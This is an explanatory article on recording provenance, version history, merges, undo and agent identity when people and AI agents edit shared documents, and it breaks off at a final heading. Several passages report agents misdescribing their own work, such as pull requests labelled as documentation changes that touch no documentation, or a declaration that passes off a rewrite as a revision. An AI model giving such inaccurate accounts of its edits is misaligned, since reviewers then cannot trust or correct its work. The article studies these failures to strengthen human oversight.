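# Provenance, version history and recorded disagreement in documents edited by people and AI agents

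## What a shared document must record when agents edit it

Many organisations keep their working knowledge in documents, wikis and code repositories that several people can change, and AI agents now edit them too. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) gives as examples specialised agents in Grammarly, Agent Mode in Microsoft Word, and general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which read and edit files directly. A shared workspace is any document, wiki, repository or memory store that several people and agents can read and change. Its designers have to decide what to record besides the text, so that people can later work out how a sentence got there and whether to believe it.

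The simplest record of edits is a word processor's change tracking, which marks each insertion and deletion with a name and a date. It works because readers can usually assume that the named person chose the words and can explain them. That assumption fails when an agent makes the edit, because the name may belong to whoever had the file open, and that person may never have looked at any spreadsheet the agent drew its figures from.

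Suppose Ana and Ben are writing a report on a pilot scheme. Ana's agent reads a spreadsheet that covers January to June and writes that the pilot cut processing time by 18 percent. Ben's agent then reads a memo on the full year and changes the figure to 11 percent. Neither agent could open the data from a third site where the pilot also ran. The report now gives only the 11 percent figure, so a reader cannot tell that it replaced a higher one, that the two figures cover different periods, or that nobody checked the third site's data.

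Both figures could be right. If processing took equally long in each half of the year before the pilot, and both sources cover the same sites, then a cut of 18 percent in the first half and 11 percent over the whole year implies a cut of only 4 percent in the second half. Anyone deciding whether to extend the pilot would want to know that the gain had mostly faded, but working that out requires the 18 percent figure, which was overwritten.

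### The basic terms

An agent here is an AI system that edits files or calls tools itself, rather than only returning text for somebody to paste. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, so Ana is the principal of one agent and Ben of the other, and their employer may be a principal of both. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium recommends for exchanging provenance information, uses "agent" more broadly, for anything that bears responsibility, including people and companies. It defines delegation as giving an agent the authority to act for another, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In its example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may not matter which student published the page, but it may matter a good deal that the department told the student to. Similarly, in the pilot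 report, Ben's request probably matters more than which copy of a model typed the number.

A revision is one recorded state of a document, linked to the state or states it came from. In Git, a version-control program widely used for software, a revision is a commit, which stores the whole state and lists its parents. A diff is the difference between two states, which a program computes and shows as additions, deletions and changes. Tracked changes in a word processor are roughly a diff with authors' names attached.

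A branch is a separate line of revisions. Ben's agent could work on a branch while Ana's version of the report stays as it was. To merge is to bring all or part of one branch into another. Git combines the changes automatically where it can, but a person may have to resolve conflicts. Git detects only conflicts in the text. If the two agents change the same line, the merge stops. If one writes "18 percent" in the summary and the other writes "11 percent" in the results, the merge can succeed and leave the report contradicting itself. An agent asked to settle the matter might write "about 15 percent", a figure from neither branch. Git's glossary uses the term "evil merge" for a merge that introduces changes found in none of the versions being merged.

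Provenance is the record of where a text or claim came from, which activities produced it and who was responsible. Lineage is the chain of those links from a passage back to its origins. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the article's provenance and traces the chart to a step that grouped government data by region, and from there to the original dataset, which she can check. She also learns that Derek grouped the data and drew the chart on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc., which she can contact.

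An activity log is a time-ordered record of actions such as reads, tool calls and edits, kept separately from the document. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to log their work automatically and in detail, but describes visibility into agents as still limited, partly because ordinary monitoring cannot match their speed and scale. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats activity logs as a separate measure from agent identifiers, which show whether an AI agent is involved and which one. If the log had no identifiers, Ana would know that something opened the memo at noon, but not whether it was an agent or which one.

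### Five records and what goes wrong without them

A workspace that kept the following five records would let a reader reconstruct the whole story of the pilot figure.

| Record | Question | Entry for the "11 percent" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who made the change, and for whom? | Ben's agent, for Ben |
| Change history | What changed? | "18 percent" became "11 percent" |
| Claim sources | On what basis? | A memo on the full year |
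| Contradictions | Who says otherwise? | Ana's agent: 18 percent, January to June |
| Observational limits | What did the editor not see? | The third site's data, which the agent could not open |

If a document doesn't record who wrote a sentence, a reader who doubts it has nobody to ask. This is close to normal. In the baseline condition of *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026), a study of how writers feel about sharing prompts with co-authors, collaborators could not tell when, how or where somebody had used AI. The researchers considered this condition the best match for Google Docs and Overleaf, and for prompting a separate tool and pasting in the result. Another condition added a placeholder reading "Generated by AI", which showed collaborators where the AI text was but not how or when it was produced.

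Recording one name for an agent's edit may not be enough. The editor in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) lets users change agents that other people created and edit and use a shared set of tasks. "Ben's agent" could therefore be running on instructions that Ana wrote. The record for such a tool would have to identify both the person who started the run and the person who wrote the instructions.

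Without a change history, one editor can erase another's work and nobody can recover it. An agent's own summary of its edit is a weak substitute. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that others can review before merging them into a repository, and found that 29.0 percent of the documentation-related ones written by agents edited no documentation file. The researchers interpret this as a failure to follow the conventions for labelling changes. The mismatch is a good reason to compute the history from stored states rather than rely on agents' summaries. Some views of that history still omit changes. Git's "blame" command shows who last modified each line of a file, but its manual page warns that the output doesn't cover deleted or replaced lines. If Ana ran it on the report, she could see Ben's agent listed beside "11 percent",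 but not the earlier figure of 18.

If a claim has no source, readers can't check it, and if somebody corrects the memo in March, nobody knows which sentences to revise. The record has to identify the version of the source as well as its title. Gil and Miles describe a reader who quotes a fact from an article that the author later changes, so that the quotation matches only the earlier version. In the pilot case, the record should also state the period the figure covers, because "18 percent, from the spreadsheet" is misleading without "January to June".

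If nobody records contradictions, the last editor's version stands and the report looks unanimous. A reader who finds the old 18 percent figure still cannot tell whether it is superseded (a later claim has replaced it) or contested (a live counter-claim disputes it). *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) proposes a workspace that keeps competing interpretations as separate candidates, each linked to its evidence, until the collaborators decide what to do with them. It is a position paper with an imagined case from financial analysis, so it shows what such a record could look like but not whether teams would maintain it.

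Observational limits are the most likely to go unrecorded, because the text itself doesn't show what the agent failed to see. Readers of the pilot report will take "the pilot cut processing time" to mean the whole pilot, including the third site. Guan and Rieh raise a broader concern that people who receive an AI synthesis may lose sight of how the system selected and weighed its sources, and of what it left out. A workspace can record some of these gaps automatically, by noting when an agent tries and fails to open a folder, or by comparing the files an agent listed with the files it opened. But if Ana's agent had never learned that there was a third site, it could not have reported the gap, and only a person who knew about the site could have added the caveat.

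### Version history, provenance and the activity log

Version history, provenance and activity logs are easy to confuse because they all describe the past of the same sentence. The version history shows Ana that "18 percent" became "11 percent" on a certain day. The provenance of the claim shows her that the 11 came from the memo. The activity log might show her that Ben's agent opened the memo, an old draft and a staff list, then failed to open the third site's folder, but it would not by itself show which of the three files supplied the number.

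In Moreau and Missier's model, a thing can derive only from something that was used, but use alone does not establish derivation. They give the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it. The painter used the paint, but the canvas does not derive from it. An activity log therefore gives an investigator only a list of possible sources for a claim, and a person or agent has to state which one the claim rests on.

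Comparing versions cannot show whether an agent revised a passage or replaced it. Xiao gives the example of a misspelt word, "recieved", which becomes "received". An agent may have corrected the word, or deleted it and independently written a new one. The text before and after is identical in both cases, so no diff can distinguish them. This hardly matters for one word, but for a paragraph it determines whether the new wording developed from Ana's argument or replaced it. Xiao's system, Reactant, has the agent declare, at the time of the edit, which old words became which new ones. The software then checks that the declared edits reproduce the new text. Xiao notes that "verified" means only that the declaration fits the stored versions, and that the links remain the agent's own account.

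A provenance record is a claim that somebody made, and it can be wrong. For example, Ben's agent could cite the memo for a number it took from the old draft. For this reason, Moreau and Missier let a set of provenance statements have its own provenance, with an author and a date. The activity log can help check these records, because a citation to a file the agent never opened is suspect.

### Why authorship does not settle truth

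Even a perfect identity record, showing that Ben's agent wrote "11 percent" at Ben's request, would not establish that the figure is correct. The memo may contain an arithmetic error that the agent copied, or the memo may be right and the agent may have taken the figure from the wrong row. Ana could have made either mistake typing by hand.

Knowing who wrote a sentence gives the reader some evidence of whether it is correct. Moreau and Missier observe that people may reasonably trust data from a respected independent organisation more than data from a lobby group. But a reputation reflects past work, and somebody still has to compare the sentence with the memo to check it. The identity record does name a person who has to answer for the sentence, though Ben may have approved the edit without reading it. Xiao notes the same limit in Reactant's records, which preserve the request and the resulting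 change but don't establish that the agent understood the request or that the text is correct.

### Four acts of oversight

To oversee an agent's edits, people need to be able to notice, trace, correct and contest them. Each of these acts depends on different records.

Readers need the change history to notice an edit, and the editor's identity to pick out agent edits for closer reading. They also need a record of the observational limits, because a diff does not show a missing site. These records do not ensure that people check the edits. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* compared the lines that agents added to 119 files with the lines that people deleted. In 17 files, people deleted more lines than the agents had added, so some reviewers did step in. In 41 files, or 34.5 percent, people deleted nothing afterwards, but a count of deleted lines cannot show whether the text was good or nobody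 read it closely.

Tracing a passage requires a record of who made each edit and where each claim came from, with the activity log as a cross-check. One of three academics who used Reactant for over four months told Xiao about being puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student. The academic traced it to an instruction to the agent that had been too vague, and found that the agent had also changed another file. A diff of one file would have missed this. The example is a single account from informal conversations, and Xiao ran no formal comparison with other tools.

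To correct the pilot report, Ana needs the earlier revision, the sources behind both figures and the note about the third site. Restoring "18 percent" alone would still leave the sentence incomplete. A proper correction includes both figures, the period each covers and a note that the third site's data are missing. She also needs a forward lineage record to find any slide or summary that has already copied the figure of 11.

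Ana contests a claim when she disagrees with it but cannot prove her point or has no authority to change the text. She needs to know who made the claim and on what basis, and she needs somewhere to attach an objection that the next edit will not remove. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026, contains nothing about recording such objections. It applies only to high-risk systems, so most writing agents would probably fall outside it. It requires that the people assigned to oversight can detect anomalies, guard against over-reliance, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Ana could use these powers to put her 18 percent back, but the next reader would again see one figure, with no sign that Ben's agent had found another.

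## Version history when people and agents edit at the same time

Ana can put her 18 percent back only if the workspace still holds it, and a workspace can lose text that nobody meant to delete. Programmers call one form of this a lost update. Suppose Ben's agent opens version 7 of the pilot report to rewrite the summary. While it works, Ana adds a sentence to the methods paragraph saying that the third site's data are missing, and saves version 8. The agent then writes back the whole file, built from version 7, and the workspace saves it as version 9. Ana's sentence is gone, and neither she nor Ben sees an error message.

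The history is now also misleading. A diff between versions 8 and 9 shows Ben's agent deleting the caveat, although the agent never saw it. Readers can tell this accident from a deliberate deletion only if they know that the agent started from version 7. A workspace should record the version each edit started from, as well as the order in which edits arrived.

People also overwrite each other's changes, but agents leave more time for it to happen. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's work as a read, a generation phase and a write. Generation can take seconds or minutes, and during that time nothing prevents others from changing the text the agent has read. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, agents wrote from outdated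 information in 1, 35 or 100 percent of cases, depending on the workload. Khan designed the workloads behind the lowest and highest figures to produce those extremes, so the results show how much the workflow matters but don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

The agent's work can disappear too. Monperrus, who built a tool for editing files alongside a coding agent, collects bug reports from three code editors. In one of these editors, Antigravity, autosave can write an empty file just before the agent writes its text. The agent then finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its write.

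### Refusing a stale write

The simplest remedy is a version check. Every write must include the number of the version it started from, and the workspace rejects the write if a newer version exists. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that keeps a counter for each file and raises it by one after each successful write. Ben's agent would submit its file with the number 7 when the counter was already at 8, so STORM would reject the write and send the agent the current text and a diff of the changes since its last read. STORM then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

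This guarantees that nobody overwrites a version newer than the one they declare, but not that the agent takes the newer text into account. If the check compares only numbers, an agent could resend its old file with the number 8 and still erase Ana's sentence. *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) describes a video editor that partly addresses this problem by refusing an agent's edit until the agent has itself read the current version.

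A check on one file also misses changes elsewhere. Ben's agent might write to an unchanged report while somebody corrects the memo that supplied its figure. STORM handles this by comparing everything the agent read with the current workspace, but agents read widely, and most changes don't affect their task. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of another agent adding a line to a log file. It proposes letting the agent decide whether a change affects its plan and redo only the steps that depended on what changed. This saves work, but the agent can miss a conflict if the model misjudges a change.

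A workspace can instead lock the document while the agent works. In Cassette-Editor, only the agent's run can save changes, and the editor refuses manual edits and undo until the run ends or pauses. This prevents lost updates, but Ana can't type in the meantime. In Khan's tests, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as unguarded operation with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking for conflicts at the moment of writing cost much less. It added about 8 percent to the tokens used on one workload and made no clear difference on the others.

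### Combining the two edits

When the workspace rejects a write, the agent can lose minutes of work, even if the two edits are unrelated. If the agent sends a patch, which lists only its changes, the workspace can often keep both edits. A patch that replaces only the summary leaves Ana's caveat in the methods paragraph intact.

The patch still has to identify the right place to edit. Liveblocks' *Agentic editing*, documentation for a toolkit for building collaborative applications, recommends a standard format, JSON Patch, partly because AI models can already use it. JSON Patch identifies items in a list by their position, which shifts when someone inserts an item earlier in the list. Zeng and Zhong cite evidence that models miscalculate such positions, and their editor uses permanent identifiers for clips and titles instead. With either method, the patch should include the version it applies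 to, so that the workspace can detect whether the target has moved or changed.

If the agent returns a whole file, a three-way merge can work out the patch afterwards. The program compares version 7 with Ana's version 8, and version 7 with the agent's file. Only Ana changed the methods paragraph and only the agent changed the summary, so it keeps both changes. Without version 7, the program couldn't tell whether Ana had added the caveat or the agent had deleted it. If both sides have changed the same passage, somebody has to choose between the two versions.

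### Merging as people type

Live editors can't pause for someone to resolve every conflict, so many of them store the document as a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, a data structure whose copies reach the same state after exchanging edits in any order. The software libraries Yjs and Automerge both provide CRDTs. In a text CRDT, each character has its own identifier, and an insertion refers to a neighbouring character instead of a numbered position. If Ana adds a paragraph at the top while the agent writes at the bottom, the agent's text still appears in the right place. If both insert text at the same point, a fixed rule puts the two insertions in the same order on every copy.

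Electric's *AI agents as CRDT peers with Yjs* (2026) describes an agent that joins a document in this way from a server, so it can keep working after its user closes the laptop. *CoWriter* (2026), a research system for writing with an AI agent, also uses Yjs to merge the agent's edits with the user's.

A CRDT does not prevent lost updates if the agent replaces the whole document, because deleting every character is a valid edit. Sim's product lets several people and an agent edit the same file. Files in its first version were CRDTs, but each time the agent produced more text, the software replaced the whole document with the new text, deleting whatever a colleague had just typed.

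Sim's second version gives the agent a private snapshot of the document. The software compares each new piece of the agent's output with this snapshot, finds the smallest change that accounts for the difference, and applies only that change to the live document. If it compared the output with the live document instead, it would treat Ana's new caveat as a discrepancy and remove it to match the agent's text. The snapshot serves much the same purpose as version 7 in the three-way merge.

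Sim tested this with two connected editors, one running the agent and the other typing between its updates. The copies always ended up the same. When the agent deleted a paragraph that a person was editing, Yjs kept the person's new words and attached them to nearby text that remained, which surprised the developers. For example, if Ana had been adding "except at the third site" to a sentence about processing time, the phrase could end up attached to a sentence about costs.

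The snapshot also keeps the agent from reacting to what others write. If Ana corrects a figure after the agent has started, the agent may still explain the old one. Khan says more generally that a consistent snapshot does not prevent outdated output, and that the system must also check that what the agent read still holds when it writes.

### Why a clean merge can be false

Suppose version 7 of the report wrongly says that the pilot cut processing time by 18 percent over the full year. Ana corrects the period, so her copy says "18 percent from January to June". Ben's agent corrects the number, so its copy says "11 percent over the full year". Either edit alone makes the sentence true. A CRDT keeps both edits and produces "11 percent from January to June", a false claim that neither of them wrote.

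A line-by-line merge would report a conflict here, but not if the time period were in a heading and the number in the paragraph below. Merging in smaller units preserves more work, but it also accepts more combinations of edits that nobody has read.

Software projects give a rough idea of how often edits merge successfully but contradict each other, because a compiler can catch some of the contradictions. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), several agents wrote code in a document that Yjs kept in sync. Every edit merged, but an inspection of 60 of the 600 runs found semantic conflicts, such as the same item declared twice, at a rate of about 5 to 10 percent. The paper also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, and it describes the measurement as preliminary. A compiler can't check prose, so a false sentence in a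 report could remain until a person noticed it.

One response is to keep agents from working on the same passage at all. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, gave pairs of coding agents a shared CRDT folder along with tools for reserving files and sending each other messages. On a financial-ledger task, an AI judge scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, later file wins | 0.456 | 12 |
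| One agent alone | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT folder only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Two agents, shared folder with reservations and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

The pairs in separate folders did worse than a single agent because one agent's main server file silently overwrote the other's, another lost update. The CRDT folder avoided that, and reservations seem to have helped further. The samples are too small to say how much each part contributed, and Cho and Lee claim only the ranking of the results. The reservations are also advisory, so an agent can still write to a file that another has reserved.

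### Keeping every version

All these methods need earlier versions for comparison, and people need them to recover from a bad merge. Systems usually keep these versions as snapshots, each identified by a hash, a short string computed from its content. Changing even one character changes the hash. In Git, each commit's hash also covers the hashes of its parents, so altering version 7 would change the hashes of versions 8 and 9. Anyone who has noted the hash of version 9 can therefore detect tampering with its history. The hashes do not prove that the name on a version is right, which identity standards address, or that the text was ever correct.

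Liveblocks advises developers to save a snapshot before each agent edit so that users can restore it. These snapshots may affect how much people let agents do. Participants in the research behind *ECHO* (2026), a system for editing presentations with AI, said they avoided using AI on nearly finished documents because they couldn't reliably undo its changes. They said they would be more willing if they could undo a whole operation at once, though such predictions are weak evidence of how people will behave. In response, ECHO saves a snapshot before every write.

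### Branches and suggestions in Patchwork

A workspace can hold back an agent's edit until somebody has looked at it, rather than leaving people to repair it afterwards. Word processors do this with suggestions, which a person accepts or rejects one at a time. A branch holds back a whole set of changes. Ink & Switch (2024), an independent research lab, explored both in Patchwork, a series of prototypes that brought version control to ordinary writing. The lab's researchers used the prototypes to write their notes on the project, and the evidence consists of their own impressions.

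Patchwork saves every change automatically and lets people group the history as they like. Ana could view a week of edits by Ben's agent as one diff, or only the edits from a single minute. Patchwork can do this because it runs on Automerge, which, as Ink & Switch explain, never deletes anything. Automerge can compute the exact difference between any two points in a document's history, down to individual characters.

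The first way of reviewing edits needed no branches. Contributors changed the document directly and could later group related edits and explain them. Ink & Switch wanted to avoid the formality of Google Docs, where writers must decide in advance whether they are editing or suggesting. The researchers liked being able to revert a recent edit regardless of later changes. They were less sure that writers need to revert a whole group at once, because prose edits are often many small, independent changes.

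The second prototype used branches. A writer could create one with a click, or move an editing session onto one afterwards. To keep things simple, the prototype did not allow branches of branches, and merging a branch deleted it. The researchers found branches useful for trying out ideas and for sending proposed changes to a co-author, though they occasionally wanted a branch of a branch.

Ink & Switch's *AI bots in version control* applies this design to agents. A bot that enforces a style guide makes its changes on a branch, the software highlights them in a diff, and the writer merges all or some of them. The history then shows which edits came from the bot. Each bot is a text prompt stored as a document with its own history, so Ana could also look up the instructions a bot had when it made an edit. In some variants the bot explained its edits in comments, which the researchers found helpful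 when deciding what to accept.

Merging only some of the changes can make the report contradict itself, for example if Ben accepts the agent's "11 percent" in the summary but overlooks the matching edit in the results. Selective merging is also technically hard. Ink & Switch reports in *Tenfold* that it is still looking for ways to represent changes in Automerge that make it easier to pick individual edits from a branch.

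A branch protects the main document from the agent's edits, but it doesn't keep the agent's information up to date. *CoAgent* criticizes giving each agent its own copy and merging later because the agents can still act on information that has since changed. The diff from Ben's branch will look just as tidy if the agent started from an outdated memo.

The last part of the design is a timeline that combines the history with writers' notes and short AI summaries of each set of edits. A merged branch appears as one item. Ink & Switch found the summaries more useful for understanding edits at a high level than any of their visual diffs. The summaries help a reviewer decide where to look, but they can omit or misdescribe an edit, so a reviewer who has to rely on a passage still needs the diff.

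### Undoing one editor's changes

An ordinary undo command reverses the latest change, which in a shared document may be somebody else's. Sim leaves the agent's edits out of each person's undo history, so people can't undo them by accident. However, to remove the agent's text on purpose, they have to delete it by hand or restore an earlier version.

Restoring an earlier version can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a person had made a later change. Each gave the same result in all four variants of the file they tried:

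| Person's later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Also erases the person's work | Leaves both edits in place | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Also erases the person's work | Leaves both edits in place | Leaves both edits in place |

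The variants differed only in character set and line endings, and no two edits happened at the same moment, so the test shows how the methods behave but not how often they succeed. It does show that exact recovery of the original text is a poor measure of success, because restoring the saved copy achieves this but destroys the person's work. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. After an agent created a table and a person added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the row. In Git, the documented command for undoing the agent's commit moved the branch back by one commit, so when a colleague had committed something afterwards, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

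*Baseline* (2025), a design for versioning structured data, describes how a program can undo one older edit and keep the later ones. If the edit took the document from state 7 to state 8, the program first works out the inverse operation, which would take state 8 back to state 7. It then adjusts that inverse for every edit made since, so that it applies to the current document. The undo becomes a new operation at the end of the history, and collaborators receive it like any other edit. If somebody has since overwritten the same value, the undo has no effect. For example, if Ben's agent changed 18 to 11 and Ana later changed 11 to 12, undoing the agent's edit leaves 12, the value the report would have if the agent had never changed it.

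This handles edits to the same text, but prose has dependencies that no program records. Ana may have read "11 percent" and added a sentence, two pages later, saying that the gain faded in the second half of the year. Undoing the agent's edit restores "18 percent" and leaves her sentence unsupported. The program treats the two passages as unrelated, so either a person has to find her sentence or the workspace needs a record that it relied on the agent's figure.

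An agent can also carry out the undo. In Cassette-Editor, the agent reads the project as it was before the unwanted step and writes a new patch that restores the old value in the current version. Zeng and Zhong gave GPT-6 Luna four requests to reverse one earlier change while keeping the later ones, and ran each request three times. The full system passed every trial, while a version with simpler tools passed a quarter of them. Both versions kept the shared project and its history, so the history was evidently not enough without tools that let the agent specify the right change. Twelve trials on short video projects are weak evidence about long documents with many authors.

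### Reactant's record of requests and edits

Patchwork's history can show that a bot changed a paragraph, but that paragraph may result from several requests. Reactant, the system in which an agent declares its own edits, records each request as a separate transaction. It works on plain-text files, such as Markdown and LaTeX, in the author's preferred editor. Xiao describes the protocol as follows.

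1. The author types a tag in angle brackets beside the passage, such as "@edit: shorten", and runs a command in an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. By default, an edit request applies to the surrounding block of text. The author can mark a narrower stretch, or protect words that must stay exactly as they are.
2. Reactant takes the first tag in the document. Its kernel, the program that keeps the records, compares the file with the last version it stored. If the file has changed in the meantime, it saves the new text as an "unbound" state, meaning that no recorded request explains the change. It then makes a working copy of the project.
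3. The agent edits the working copy and submits a declaration, which Xiao calls a structured edit witness. This lists each span of text that the agent added, deleted or transformed, with its exact position and wording before and after.
4. The kernel checks that the quoted text sits at those positions in the two snapshots, and that the declared edits turn the old text into the new one with nothing left over. It also compares the working copy with the original project to find every file the agent changed.
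5. If the check succeeds, the kernel stores both states together with the request, the declaration, the available details of the model and hashes of the files supplied as context. It then installs the new text, and Reactant moves on to the next tag.

Reactant allows only one open transaction per project. If Ana changes the real files while the agent is working, the kernel's version check rejects the agent's edit instead of installing it over hers.

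The declaration is there because two snapshots can't show whether the agent corrected a word, such as "recieved", or deleted it and wrote it again. The same sentence in Xiao's example contains "the the editor", and the snapshots don't show which "the" the agent removed.

The kernel's check can't settle this either. A declaration that lists a deletion and an addition reproduces the new sentence just as well as one that lists a transformation, so by Xiao's rules the kernel should accept both. The check catches an agent that leaves out an edit or misquotes the text, but not one that deletes Ana's paragraph, writes a new one and declares it a transformation of hers. The history would then show her paragraph as the ancestor of text that was not based on it.

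The check also does not test whether the agent understood the request. If Ana asked for 18 to become 11 and the agent typed 81, the edit would pass as long as the agent declared it.

Recording the links at the time of the edit still has an advantage over guessing them later. An agent can declare a link incorrectly, but a program that compares old versions months later has even less information. Cohen argues similarly in *More on Version Control* that settling each software diff when a programmer commits it would make it safer to combine or reorder commits afterwards.

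### What Reactant's users found in the history

Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it, and the paper traces the history of its own introduction. That history contains 62 states: one starting text, 38 successful requests to agents and 23 unbound states. Of the requests, 18 were for general edits, 8 for proofreading, 6 for filling a placeholder, 4 for citations and 2 for discussion. Codex handled 20 of them and Claude Code 18.

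More than a third of the recorded states therefore have no request attached, even though the author was committed to using the system. These unbound states may contain the author's own typing, pasted text or the output of another AI tool, and the record can't distinguish them. Each one also combines all changes since the previous state, so two people's changes could appear as one.

The trace recovers a good deal of the history of individual sentences. In one passage, the first request produced an argument that authors benefit from staying in their own editor. The second added a description of another research system, with a citation to a demonstration paper. The third replaced that citation with one to the original paper. The fourth was to drop the system's name and explain how the argument "aligns with prior findings". A co-author could see from this that the source was added after the claim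 it is cited for, and might want to check that it supports the claim, since the trace doesn't show what the source found.

Evidence from other users comes from three of Xiao's colleagues, all experienced academic writers. Each used Reactant for over four months and made at least 100 requests across at least three projects. One traced a student's puzzling passage to a vague instruction, and also used the history to distinguish their own writing from text that AI had proofread or generated. Another often switched between agents because of usage limits and valued having one history for all of them. The third usually asked an agent why a sentence read as it did, then checked the answer against the stored record.

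The third colleague's habit is sensible, since the agent's explanation may be wrong and the record exists so that people can check it. But all three are colleagues whom Xiao invited to try the system and who kept using it. No trial has compared Reactant with Git and a saved chat, so nobody yet knows whether it helps people trace a doubtful sentence faster or more accurately.

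## Identity and provenance standards

A version history can list "Ben's agent" only if the agent signed in as something other than Ben. Many agents work through the account of the person who launched them, so the history lists the agent's edits under that person's name.

### What identifies an agent's edit

Fully identifying the edit behind "11 percent" would mean recording the agent's own account or key, its principal, the model and version, the instruction, and the agent's permissions at the time.

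An account or key lets the workspace check which agent is connecting, as a password does for a person. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to facts that software can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would recheck these facts at every critical operation.

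The model and version matter because an account name can stay the same while the software behind it changes. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity organisation, includes "identity drift" among the risks of agents, meaning that an agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorization levels stay the same. Suppose Ben's employer moved his agent to a new model in February, and the new model turned out to misread tables. Ana would want a list of every edit the agent had made since the switch, and she couldn't get one from the account name alone.

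Two agents on the same model can also behave very differently if their instructions differ. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a community group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID sign-in standards, points out that current systems have no standard way to represent this difference. The workspace therefore has to store Ben's request and any standing instructions the agent was following, including those Ana wrote.

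An agent's permissions help explain what it missed. Ben might have been able to open the third site's folder even if his agent had no access to it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person be allowed to do only what both the agent and the person have permission to do. Under that rule, an agent will sometimes be unable to open a file that its principal could easily have opened, had the principal known.

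An agent may have permission to make an edit that is still inappropriate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorizing everything it might do there. For example, Ben's agent could have permission to edit the whole report when Ben had only asked it to fix one heading. To tell whether an edit went beyond the request, a reviewer needs to see Ben's instruction as well as the agent's permissions.

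### Editing under a person's account

When an agent signs in with a person's password, key or session, its actions look the same in the logs as that person's. The OpenID Foundation group calls this the most pressing security threat affecting agents today. Its members report that private equity firms have assistants that use partners' credentials to read SharePoint files and email, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. These are individual members' accounts, so they don't show how common the practice is.

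*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same habit as common. It also covers agents that run on a person's computer under that person's account, which is convenient for writing documents and building spreadsheets.

In the pilot report, the history would show that Ben changed "18 percent" to "11 percent". If Ben didn't remember the edit, neither he nor Ana could tell whether he or his agent had made it. If Ana later found that the agent had read the wrong row of the memo, she would want to check its other edits, but the history would mix them with Ben's own. She also couldn't revoke the agent's access without locking Ben out.

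If Ben had typed the wrong figure by hand, the same confusion would let him blame the agent, and nobody could prove him wrong. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that people cannot credibly deny what they did. NIST says that agents running commands with a user's authorization undermine non-repudiation.

Separate accounts for agents don't show which agent acted if several agents share one. Thakker gives the example of a proxy, a program that attaches credentials to agents' requests so that the agents never see them. If the proxy uses a single credential for all of them, every agent looks the same in the logs.

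### How delegation works

Alternatively, the agent can use its own identity and show that it is acting for somebody. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should use this kind of delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The usual starting point is OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your files" screens. Applied to the pilot report, it would work roughly as follows.

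1. Ben signs in and approves what his agent may do, such as reading the memo folder and editing the report.
2. An authorization server gives the agent a token, a piece of data that states who the agent is, whom it acts for, what it may do and when the permission expires.
3. The agent sends the token with each request to the workspace.
4. The workspace checks the token and writes both names in the history.

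OAuth's token exchange extension has separate fields for the person and the software acting for them. It treats impersonation as a different case, in which the token identifies only the person.

Some agents have no single person to name as their principal. Thakker gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets for a whole company. He would run it under its own identity, with permissions limited to that job. A bot that enforces a house style across every report would be similar, and its principal would be the organisation.

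NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, so a log entry for Ben's agent shows only that somebody presented the agent's token. Some newer methods also require the sender to prove that it holds a matching key. Short lifetimes help too, because a stolen token then works only briefly. The OpenID Foundation group recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen tokens in use that last four months.

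Delegation becomes harder to record when one agent calls another. Ben's agent might ask a second agent to extract figures from the memo, and that agent might ask a third to write the sentence. The OpenID Foundation group describes such a chain, in which the last service receives only a request from "Agent D", with no information about the person who started the chain. OAuth's exchange extension can list earlier actors inside a token, but the group says that existing token formats don't represent such chains cleanly. It recommends passing along the request's origin and narrowing the permissions at every step.

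### Where the identity standards stand in late 2026

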